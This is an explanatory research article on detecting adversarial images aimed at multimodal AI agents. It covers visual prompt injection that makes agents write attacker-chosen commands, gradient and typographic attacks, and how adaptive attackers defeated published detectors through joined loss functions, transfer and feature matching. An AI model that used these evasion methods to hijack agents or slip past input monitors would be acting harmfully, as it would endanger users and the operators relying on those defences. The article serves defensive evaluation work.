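# Can feature-level anomaly detection in vision encoders withstand adaptive attackers?

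## How image attacks on AI agents work and what a feature-level detector looks for

Feature-level anomaly detection is a proposed defence for AI systems that take in images. It monitors the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an image, and raises an alarm when they differ from the numbers that ordinary images produce. The defence matters most for multimodal agents, which take in both images and text and act through tools such as a web browser. In visual prompt injection, an attacker who controls part of what an agent sees, such as one picture on a web page, can sometimes make the agent follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's.

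Detectors of altered images have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated all ten detectors it examined. Detectors from the 2020s work inside much larger models and use internal quantities that people can partly interpret. It is still unclear whether that helps against an attacker who has studied the detector.

### From screenshot to action

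An agent that works from screenshots runs in a loop. One turn of it, in the notation of Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, is

a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the current screenshot, p is the prompt (the developer's standing instructions plus the user's request), h_t is the record of earlier screenshots and actions, and π is the model that picks the next action a_t. The attacker controls some or all of x_t but none of the other terms.

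The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the dimensions at every stage of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, so we can use this model to follow the screenshot further. Suppose the screenshot is 896 by 896 pixels, with each pixel stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The software resizes images so that each side is a multiple of 28, which 896 already is, and then cuts them into square patches 14 pixels wide. This screenshot yields 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. The vision encoder, a network of 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers and mixes in information from other patches. A small projection network then joins each group of four neighbouring vectors and maps it to a single vector of the width the language model uses, which is 2,048 numbers in the smallest version. The result is 1,024 vectors, which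 matches the figure in *VTCBench* (2025) for an image of this size.

These vectors then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026), a token being the unit of text the model processes. Nothing in this design marks them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, feed visual signals into several layers of the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which introduces a detector called SAEgis, uses the older design because the path of the visual information is easier to follow there.

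The model outputs text, and the agent's interface turns some of that text into actions. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that recognises a fixed set of written commands, such as one for pressing the Enter key, and carries them out on the computer. To cause an action, an attacker has to get the model to write a command in exactly the format the interface recognises.

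### Perturbation attacks

A perturbation attack changes pixel values slightly, within a fixed limit, to control the model's output. Researchers usually set the limit on the largest change to any single value. If δ is the change and ε the limit, the rule is

max |δ_i| ≤ ε

A limit of 16/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 16 steps out of 255, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Carlini and Wagner instead measure the overall Euclidean size of the change, and some attacks are measured by how many pixels differ. Limits also vary between experiments. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allowed about 32 steps within one region of a web page. These measures only roughly capture whether a person would notice the change, since a 16-step change is far easier to see on a flat blue background than in a photograph of gravel.

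In a simple example, Aichberger and colleagues altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social media page. The image looks ordinary to a person, but when the agent takes a screenshot during an unrelated task, the patch causes the model to write a command that the attacker chose in advance.

Attackers find such changes by gradient-based optimisation. They choose a target text y and a loss L, a number that shrinks as the model's output f(x + δ) approaches y, and then solve

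minimise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to max |δ_i| ≤ ε

The gradient of L shows which way to change each colour value in the image slightly to bring the output closer to y. The attacker changes all the values a little, pulls any that exceed the limit back to it, and repeats. Aichberger and colleagues needed up to 600 rounds for one desktop screenshot and one user request, and about 74,000 for a single patch that worked on three models.

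Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, known as white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the system's responses and has to rely on transfer, which means optimising the image on a model whose parameters are public and hoping that it also works on the private one. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, use several public vision encoders at once as stand-ins, reasoning that widely adopted encoders resemble whatever the hidden system contains.

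Attacks transfer inconsistently between models. The patch that Aichberger and colleagues optimised on three models failed on a fourth from the same family. Yet Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* that earlier attacks built on public encoders exceeded 90% success at making closed commercial models misdescribe an image. The attacks' different goals probably explain much of this gap. To change a description, the attacker only has to shift the general meaning of the image vectors, whereas a working command requires the model to produce exact text.

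### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack places readable text in the image. The standard demonstration uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of candidate labels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph with the word "tiger" written across it. The word can be enough to pull the classification towards "tiger", whatever the photograph contains.

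An AI agent may treat text in an image as an instruction. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser followed commands written in a screenshot, even when the writing was too faint for the user to notice. They suspected that a separate text-recognition program had extracted the words but could not confirm this because Comet's code is closed. If the words reach the language model through text recognition, they bypass the vision encoder, and a detector that monitors the encoder's activations would miss them.

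Both attacks enter through the pixels, but they exploit different weaknesses. A perturbation makes the encoder produce vectors that do not match what the picture shows. In a typographic attack, the encoder correctly represents words that are in the image, and the fault lies in how the model treats them afterwards. A perturbation also does not need to carry an instruction. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) optimises images so that an agent choosing among the items on a page picks the attacker's item.

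Ding and colleagues describe a trade-off between perturbations, which are hard to see but imprecise, and written instructions, which are precise but conspicuous. Their own attack uses a perturbation to strengthen a faint text overlay, so the two types can overlap.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

The vectors inside a network are its activations. A feature is a direction or unit among them that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as fur or printed letters. The simplest tool for reading one is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations:

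score(x) = w · x + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, then flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Probes began as a way to find out what information a network holds at each layer, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and later became safety monitors. They need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations.

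A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may have nothing to do with attacks. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for injected text instructions. The text's length and position in the conversation, without any access to the model, were enough to score 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual measure, which is the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless input (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The standard probes raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to between 4% and 27%. The same could happen with an image probe if its attacked and clean training images differ in some incidental way, such as file compression.

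Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds an activation vector x from a few features out of many thousands. In the version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets out, encoding and reconstruction are

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc computes one number for every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then sums the surviving features' directions, each scaled by its number in z, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the same scheme to vision models, but sets negative values to zero before the selection. SAEgis uses 32,768 features and keeps 64. It trains its autoencoders on 500,000 samples from a general image dataset,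 with no adversarial training.

Autoencoders separate concepts only partially. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that in CLIP and a similar encoder, SigLIP, each autoencoder unit comes closer to representing a single concept than the encoder's own units do. Joseph and colleagues, using autoencoders with no fixed k, counted 300 to 700 active features for a typical image patch in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. A detector has to distinguish any trace of an attack from this background activity.

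### Three meanings of anomaly detection

Researchers use "anomaly detection" for at least three different measurements, and the SAEgis experiments include all of them.

A distance-based detector stores the average activation vector of clean images and measures how far a new image's activations are from it. The SAEgis paper's comparison version also stores an average for attacked images and classifies a new image by its similarity to the two averages. This version doesn't use an autoencoder.

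A detector can use reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as its alarm score. An autoencoder that has seen only ordinary images should reconstruct unusual activations poorly. However, SAEgis found negligible differences in this error between clean and attacked images and dropped the measure. This may be because a perturbation produces an unusual mixture of ordinary features, which the autoencoder can reconstruct as well as any other mixture.

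SAEgis detects attacks by counting active features that tend to respond to them. To find these features, it scores each feature in an image by combining the feature's peak strength with the number of image positions where it is active. It averages each feature's score over attacked images, subtracts the average over clean ones, and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference. For a new image x, it computes N(x), the average number of those features active per image position, and flags the image if N(x) exceeds a threshold.

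The feature count is an anomaly detector only in a loose sense, because its threshold comes from clean images but its list of features comes from attacks the developers already had. An attack that works through features outside the list does not raise the count. Measuring distance from the clean average uses no list that could go out of date, but the distance will also be large for harmless images of an unfamiliar kind, such as a medical scan when the clean set held holiday photographs.

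### What the attacker knows, and what the attack must achieve

How well any of these measurements works depends on who is attacking. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge about the detector:

- An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware that a detector exists and attacks the model alone.
- An attacker with limited knowledge is aware of the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transfer.
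- An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector's parameters and can compute gradients through it.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack to defeat the defence as well as the model, and has either limited or perfect knowledge of that defence. Attackers are harder to defend against the more they know. A detector that misses attacks from people unaware of it will therefore miss adaptive attacks too, and one that withstands attackers with perfect knowledge will also withstand those with limited knowledge.

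An adaptive attacker has two goals at once. If D is the detector's alarm score, the problem from the section on perturbations becomes

minimise L(f(x + δ), y) + λ D(x + δ), subject to max |δ_i| ≤ ε

The weight λ balances the two goals. The detector flags the image if λ is too small, while too large a value produces an image that evades detection but doesn't control the model. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious form of the sum often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker optimised the wrong quantity.

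The second goal burdens the attacker, because controlling an agent is already hard. In the 600 trials of Liu and colleagues, the attacker's target text appeared in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer happened in 20.3%. A detector could be useful just by lowering the last figure. But attackers can publish many images with little effort. Aichberger and colleagues point out that with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems.

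### Why false alarms set the terms

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so recall (the share of attacks flagged) means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). The usual procedure is to fix the false positive rate first and then measure recall. SAEgis targets a rate of 2% by setting its threshold so that 2% of clean images score above it. SnapGuard sets the threshold of its visual test in the same way.

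Even a 2% false positive rate is high for an agent. Suppose an agent views a million screenshots, 100 of which contain an attack, and the detector has a recall of 95%. It catches 95 attacks and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is real. If false alarms were independent, a task that takes 50 screenshots would have about a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The operator would have to lower the false positive rate substantially, which would also reduce recall.

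The rate also holds only for inputs like those used to set the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for harmful text requests, found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Kale and Vishwanath set their threshold on normal traffic and measured recall on the attacks that had fooled the agent. For adaptive attacks, measuring recall this way matters as much as setting the threshold on normal traffic, because an image that evades the detector but no longer controls the model does not harm the defender.

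### Whether an attack must leave a trace

Feature-level detection assumes that malicious content leaves detectable traces, an assumption Du and colleagues state for their own screenshot detector. A reasonable argument for this is that when a model receives an image only through its encoder, a perturbation must change the encoder's vectors to change the output, so there is some difference to find.

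But an attacked image can differ from its original without differing from ordinary images, and the defender never sees the original. The 1,024 vectors of the example screenshot contain about two million numbers, which the detector reduces to a single score, so an attacker can alter the vectors in many ways without raising it. Carlini and Wagner concluded from their ten cases that the properties thought to be intrinsic to attacked images were by-products of particular attack methods. The assumption that attacked images have unusual features is even weaker for typographic attacks, because the features that respond to writing are active on almost every web page.

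Either an attack must leave a trace in the features to work, or only attackers who are unaware of the detector leave one. The detector would have high recall against unaware attackers in both cases, so only tests in which the attacker optimises against the detector can show which is true.

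## Ten detectors broken in 2017

In 2016 and 2017 researchers published many methods for detecting adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten of these methods, from seven papers, with the same algorithm. They found no public code for seven of the ten, even after contacting the researchers, so they rebuilt those methods.

The experiments used two collections of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, each 32 pixels on a side. The undefended networks labelled 99.4% of MNIST images and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacker had to make the network produce one chosen wrong label out of ten, a much simpler goal than making an agent write an exact command.

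### The attack and its measure of success

The attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. For an original image x and an altered image x′, it solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Here Z(x′)_i is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The loss ℓ falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and it stops falling once the score for t is higher by κ. With a larger κ, the network mislabels the resulting images more confidently, and the images are more likely to fool other networks too. The constant c sets how much more the attack can change the image to reduce ℓ by a given amount, and the attacker finds a good value for it by binary search.

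This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change. A defence can therefore succeed either by preventing the attack from finding an image that works or by forcing a change so large that a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner report the average Euclidean size of the change, which they call distortion. It was 2.05 on their undefended MNIST network.

### A second classifier

The most direct way to detect attacks is to train a network on examples of them. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) retrained the classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST, against an attacker unaware of the detector, the extra label caught 98.5% of attacks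 and the separate network caught 98%.

To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven labels. If Z_F holds the classifier's scores for the ten digits and Z_D is the detector's score, positive for "adversarial", the joined function is

G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for the ten digits

G(x)_11 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

As long as the highest digit score is positive, G outputs the eleventh label exactly when Z_D is above zero. The attacker can treat G as an ordinary classifier and run the usual attack on it. Any image that G labels as the wrong digit has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

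As an example with invented numbers, suppose the image shows a 7 and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a 3. An attack on the classifier alone might end with a score of 10 for the 3 and 9 for the 7. If Z_D is 1.5, the eleventh label scores (1.5 + 1) × 10 = 25, so the detector flags the image. The eleventh label is now the 3's strongest rival, which makes ℓ equal to 25 − 10 = 15. The attack therefore keeps changing pixels, now mostly to lower the detector's score. Once Z_D has fallen to −0.4, the eleventh label scores only 6, so the 3 has the highest score and the image passes.

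This attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The network with the extra label already had its detector built in as the eleventh label, so the attacker did not need to join a classifier and a detector. The attack on it also succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.26. An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well. When the attacker and the defender each trained on half of the data, 98% of the attacks transferred, whether or not the defence was present.

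Gong and colleagues had reported that their detector withstood a "second-round" attack, in which they took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again to fool the detector. The detector still flagged all of them. But they used fast gradient methods, which move every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient, and the second round targeted only the detector. Their other results already suggested that the detector had learned features specific to one attack setting. When trained on CIFAR-10 attacks of size 0.03, it caught 99.97% of attacks of that size but only 0.3% of attacks of size 0.01.

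Grosse and colleagues had also tested informed attackers, who built the attack on a substitute network and transferred it. On MNIST, the defended network flagged most of these images. They now acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat the approach, though these attacks require more computation.

### A detector on inner activations

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small convolutional network to one layer of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to distinguish the activations of clean images from those of attacked ones. This detector was similar to a linear probe but more flexible. Against most attacks, it worked best when attached to a middle layer, which they attributed to that layer's combination of abstract features and full spatial detail. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector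 was more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's own accuracy below 30%.

Carlini and Wagner's copy of the detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against their stronger attack, still made without knowledge of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They found the training very sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned copy might have done somewhat better.

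The targeted attack used the same joined function G and defeated the detector completely. Distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. The attacker did not need the detector's parameters. In a transfer test on MNIST, 84% of attacks built on one copy of the detector also worked against another, and allowing 28% more distortion raised this to 98%.

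Metzen and colleagues had already found this weakness. Their own informed attacker maximised a weighted sum of the two networks' errors,

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

where J_cls is the classifier's error, J_det is the detector's error and σ sets the balance. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then retrained the detector on attacks generated afresh against its current state, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

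Carlini and Wagner seem to have attacked only the plain detector, because they describe its training as identical to that of the separate yes/no network. The hardened version may have been more resistant. But 70% accuracy on a balanced test means the miss rate and false alarm rate average up to 30%, which is far too high for an agent that views thousands of harmless screenshots.

### Principal components

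Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which a set of vectors varies, from most variation to least. For image pixels, the early components capture most of the differences between images, and the late ones capture almost none. One of the ten detectors relied on the observation that adversarial images have unusual weight on the late components.

On MNIST this was true, and the detector caught attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the blank border around the digits. Border pixels are almost always zero in clean images, so the last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe the border, and ordinary attacks change these components. An attacker who changes only the early components leaves the border unchanged and evades the detector.

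*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) is the revised version of a paper that proposed reducing each input to its first few components, which hides the later ones from the classifier. Fooling a simple network took nearly three times as much distortion when it kept 25 components as when it kept all 784. However, an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to attack, and adding the reduction to a convolutional network did not help.

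Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied the analysis to activations instead of pixels. In a late layer of VGG, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, some adversarial images had values 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average on late components. A detector that used this difference was over 99% accurate. Li and Li abandoned it because the late components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the unusual values without weakening the attack.

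Li and Li's final detector summarises the values in each convolutional filter's output by their minimum, maximum, three percentiles and a measure based on principal components. A series of linear classifiers, one per layer, then classifies these summaries. The detector reached an accuracy of 83.4% on AlexNet, an older network, and 90.7% on VGG. Li and Li argued that attackers could not use gradients against it because its statistics are not differentiable. This is doubtful, because a maximum or a percentile either equals one of the values it summarises or lies between two of them, so a small change in those values carries through to it. Ordinary networks are trained by passing gradients through layers that take maxima.

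Carlini and Wagner report no attack tailored to this detector, because it failed against attackers unaware of it. The first layer's classifier caught 62% of attacks on MNIST while flagging 37% of clean images, and the whole series of classifiers flagged 92% of clean images.

The second figure may be unfair to the original design. Li and Li's detector accepts an image as soon as one layer's classifier labels it normal. Carlini and Wagner describe the reverse, a detector that rejects an image if any classifier does, so each layer adds false alarms. The first-layer result does not depend on this rule, but Li and Li also reported modest accuracy for single layers, between 57.5% and 84.1%. The evidence against this detector is therefore weaker than that against the other two that use internal layers. However, the original rule is easier for an informed attacker to beat, because an image only has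 to look normal at one layer.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how typical an image's activations are of the label it receives. If φ(x) is the activation vector in the last hidden layer and X_t is the set of training images with the predicted label t, the density score is

K(x) = Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

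The width σ here is unrelated to the σ in the attack by Metzen and colleagues. A training image with similar activations adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds nearly 0. The detector flags an image if its sum is low. It closely resembles the distance-based detectors of the 2020s, except that it compares the image with many stored examples instead of one average.

Feinman and colleagues reasoned that real images of a class occupy a thin region of the space of possible images. A perturbation that does not change what an image shows should push it out of that region and towards the region of the wrong class, without quite entering it. When they followed several MNIST images through an attack, the density for the true class fell and that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the predicted label changed.

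On CIFAR-10 the two papers reached opposite results. Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of images altered with a Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% had a higher density, which makes detection by this method impossible. The size of the changes probably explains much of the disagreement. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts, and their average distortion was 2.70. Carlini and Wagner searched for the closest adversarial image, and their distortions on undefended CIFAR-10 networks were around 0.2. The two papers also used different networks.

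The density score did work on MNIST against unaware attackers. To defeat it there, Carlini and Wagner added a second term to the loss:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m , 0 )

The constant m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the term is zero once the altered image looks more typical than half of them. The attack first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until it also passed the detector. This raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes.

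Keeping the stored examples secret did not help the defender. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, could build a separate density estimate and succeed with the same distortion.

### Testing images in sets

The second scheme from Grosse and colleagues tests whether a whole set of images comes from the same distribution as the training data. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two sets, across all functions in a chosen family. The test compares this difference with the differences found after shuffling the images at random between the sets.

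In the original experiments, 50 attacked images were usually enough for a confident detection. When Carlini and Wagner used the stronger attack, the test missed a set of 100 MNIST images, even though the attacker had done nothing to avoid detection. They therefore report no attack designed specifically to evade the test. The test would be of limited use to an agent in any case, because it cannot identify which image in a set is malicious, and one malicious image may be enough to hijack the agent.

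### Blurring and randomisation

Li and Li also proposed replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it before classification, a method they called overly simplistic. This blur is meant to cancel the perturbation rather than detect it. It undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks by attackers unaware of the defense. But a convolutional layer can compute the same average, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the enlarged network. Their attack needed no more distortion than it did without the blur.

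The last scheme, also from Feinman and colleagues, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in a network. They left dropout on after training, ran each image through the network many times, and measured how much the outputs varied. If F_r(x) is the vector of probabilities from one random run, the uncertainty is

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

The detector runs the network several times with different units turned off, and its score is zero if every run gives the same output. Clean images were expected to keep the same label whichever units were off, while the labels of adversarial images would vary because they depended on particular units. The detector caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST, with under 1% false alarms.

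### A failed attack on a weak defence

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with the same kind of joined function as before, replacing the detector's score with U(x) minus the alarm threshold. The attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Judged by this attack alone, the defence would have seemed fairly strong.

The fault was in the loss function, where U uses the network's probabilities while the rest of the loss uses raw scores. Large changes in the raw scores barely affect the probabilities when the network is confident, but small changes affect them a lot when it is uncertain. The size of U's gradient therefore varies by orders of magnitude during the attack, and no single value of the constant c could balance the goals throughout. The function G had avoided this problem with the other detectors because it used raw scores and was mostly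 linear.

For the second attempt they removed U from the loss. They drew K fixed networks, each with a different random set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σ_j ℓ_{Z_j}(x′), for j = 1 to K

If all K networks give the wrong label the attacker wants, a newly drawn network will probably give it too, and the uncertainty will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

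On CIFAR-10, dropout made the attack harder than any other defence did. It raised the distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, although people could not see the change. On MNIST the distortion reached 3.68. An attacker who cannot predict which units dropout will turn off has to find an image that works on many networks at once, much like an attacker who cannot see the network at all. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

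Some of the hardened detector's 70% accuracy may be due to a similar fault, since Metzen and colleagues tested it with only one way of combining the two networks' errors.

### What MNIST hid

Several detectors looked effective only because researchers had tested them on handwritten digits. The table compares how they performed against Carlini and Wagner's attack when the attacker did not know about the detector.

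| Scheme | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse and colleagues) | Caught 98.5% | Needed 40% false alarms to catch 70% |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Caught 98% | Needed 40% false alarms to catch 70% |
| Late components of the pixels | Detected attacks | Found no difference from clean images |
| Filter statistics, first layer (Li and Li) | Caught 62% with 37% false alarms | Caught 56% with 40% false alarms |
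| Density in the last hidden layer (Feinman and colleagues) | Detected attacks | Scored 80% of attacked images as more typical than their originals |
| Test on sets of images (Grosse and colleagues) | Missed a set of 100 | Missed a set of 10,000 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |

MNIST digits are uniform, with blank borders and ten tight clusters of shapes, so almost any disturbance stands out. Photographs vary much more, so an altered image can more easily resemble an ordinary one. The dropout detector is the exception to this pattern and did better on photographs than on digits. Web pages vary even more than photographs, so a detector's results on a narrow set of photographs may not carry over to an agent's screenshots.

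The best defences on MNIST forced attackers to distort images almost enough for people to notice, but none of the ten detectors did so on CIFAR-10.

### Advice on testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner drew up recommendations for anyone proposing a detector, and remarked that most of the papers they examined had followed none of them:

- Test against the strongest known iterative attacks. Fast gradient methods are acceptable as a first check, but most detectors that catch them fail against stronger attacks.
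- Show that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector fails. This means building a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector, and minimising it with a strong attack.
- Report recall together with the false positive rate, ideally recall at a false positive rate of 1%. An accuracy of 60% could describe a useful detector that never raises a false alarm, or a useless one.
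- Use more than one collection of images, and harder ones as defences improve.
- Publish the code.

The second recommendation is the hardest to follow, since researchers who test their own detector must find the best attack on it themselves. Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors built from another neural network were the least effective, and reasoned that if a perturbation can fool one network, it can fool two. A later theorem relates the difficulty of detection to that of classification more formally. The developers of some later detectors did test them against informed attackers, and the main dispute became how well they had chosen the attackers' loss functions.

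## Later detectors that had already been tested against informed attackers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no researchers who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it against adaptive attacks, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the published figure. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. The thirteen are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, but they reported on every defence they chose.

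Five of the thirteen include a detector:

- The "odds" detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift towards another label.
- A generative classifier rejects images whose label probabilities are unusual for the label they receive.
- A two-check detector measures how much noise changes the classifier's output, and how many attack steps it takes to change the label.
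- A set of detector networks, one for each label, checks whether the image really belongs to the label the classifier chose.
- A speech detector compares the transcript of part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript.

### Matching the features of a clean image

An ordinary attack aims only at the wrong label, and whatever else it does to the network's activations is a side effect that a detector may notice. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced an attack that aims at the activations themselves. The attacker takes the image x to be altered and a clean image x* that already has the label the attacker wants, and solves

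minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x*)‖², subject to max |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

Here φ gives the activation vector at a chosen inner layer. The altered image x′ still looks like x to a person, but from that layer onwards the network processes it as if it were x*. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Sabour and colleagues converted the activation vectors of altered images back into pictures, which resembled the target image.

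This attack directly threatens feature monitors because, in an ordinary network, everything after the chosen layer depends on the image only through φ. If the match is exact, the later layers give the same label as they would for x*, and any detector that reads those layers gives the same score. A detector with a 2% false positive rate would therefore accept about 98% of perfect copies. The attacker needs the network's parameters but not the detector's, and does not have to know what the detector measures. The attacker also has only one quantity to minimise, and so no longer has to find the weight λ that balances the model's loss against the alarm score.

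The CIFAR-10 version of the generative classifier takes its input from an inner layer of a VGG network, then runs three further networks on random samples and combines four scores for each label. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's own measure of unusualness, which was slow and failed. They then matched the scores that one of the three networks gives to a clean image of another class, which succeeded 99% of the time. Finally, they ignored the three later networks and their scores and matched the VGG features directly, which succeeded every time.

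The attack's match is only as close as the limit ε allows, and a detector that reads layers before the matched one may still find a difference. Tramèr and colleagues also cite evidence that matching is hard against classifiers that are adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacks generated afresh against the current network. They expected the attack to fail against the odds detector if that detector used such a classifier.

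Matching is also harder to use against agents. An attacker targeting a classifier can use any picture of the target class as x*. To make an agent write an exact command, the attacker would need a clean image that already makes the model write it, and ordinary pictures rarely do. Matching is probably better suited to coarser goals, such as making an agent mistake one product for another.

### The odds detector

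Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published the odds detector in 2019. With Z(x)_i again the classifier's raw score for label i, and y the label it predicts, the detector computes for every other label

s_i(x) = average over noise η of [ (Z(x + η)_i − Z(x + η)_y) − (Z(x)_i − Z(x)_y) ]

The detector flags the image if any s_i is above its threshold. Its developers reasoned that an ordinary attack moves an image into a small region of the wrong label, surrounded by the true one, so noise pushes the scores back towards the true label. They reported 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10.

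Tramèr and colleagues noticed that s_i can be high because noise may easily change the label or because the classifier may be unusually confident without noise. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the boundary between labels, where noise has a large effect. Attacks that use their whole pixel limit usually make the classifier too confident. The developers had tested an informed attack that averaged over noise, but it addressed only the first cause. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose raw scores matched those of a clean image from another class, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they matched the scores under noise as well, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

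In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently developed a similar attack. For each label, they averaged the scores of clean images with and without noise, then altered images to imitate both averages. At one of the four noise levels, with a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.9% of standard attacks, 48.8% of noise-averaged attacks and 2.2% of the imitations.

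They then tried to repair the defence by training a small network to recognise the imitations from their scores, and it caught 62.7% of them. When the attacker added this network's output to the loss, recall fell to 1.7%. Next they ran 25 rounds of attacking the network and retraining it on the new attacks. The final version caught 83.1% of the original imitations, but only 2.9% of attacks made against it. Both adaptive results are below the 5% false positive rate, so attacked images were flagged less often than clean ones.

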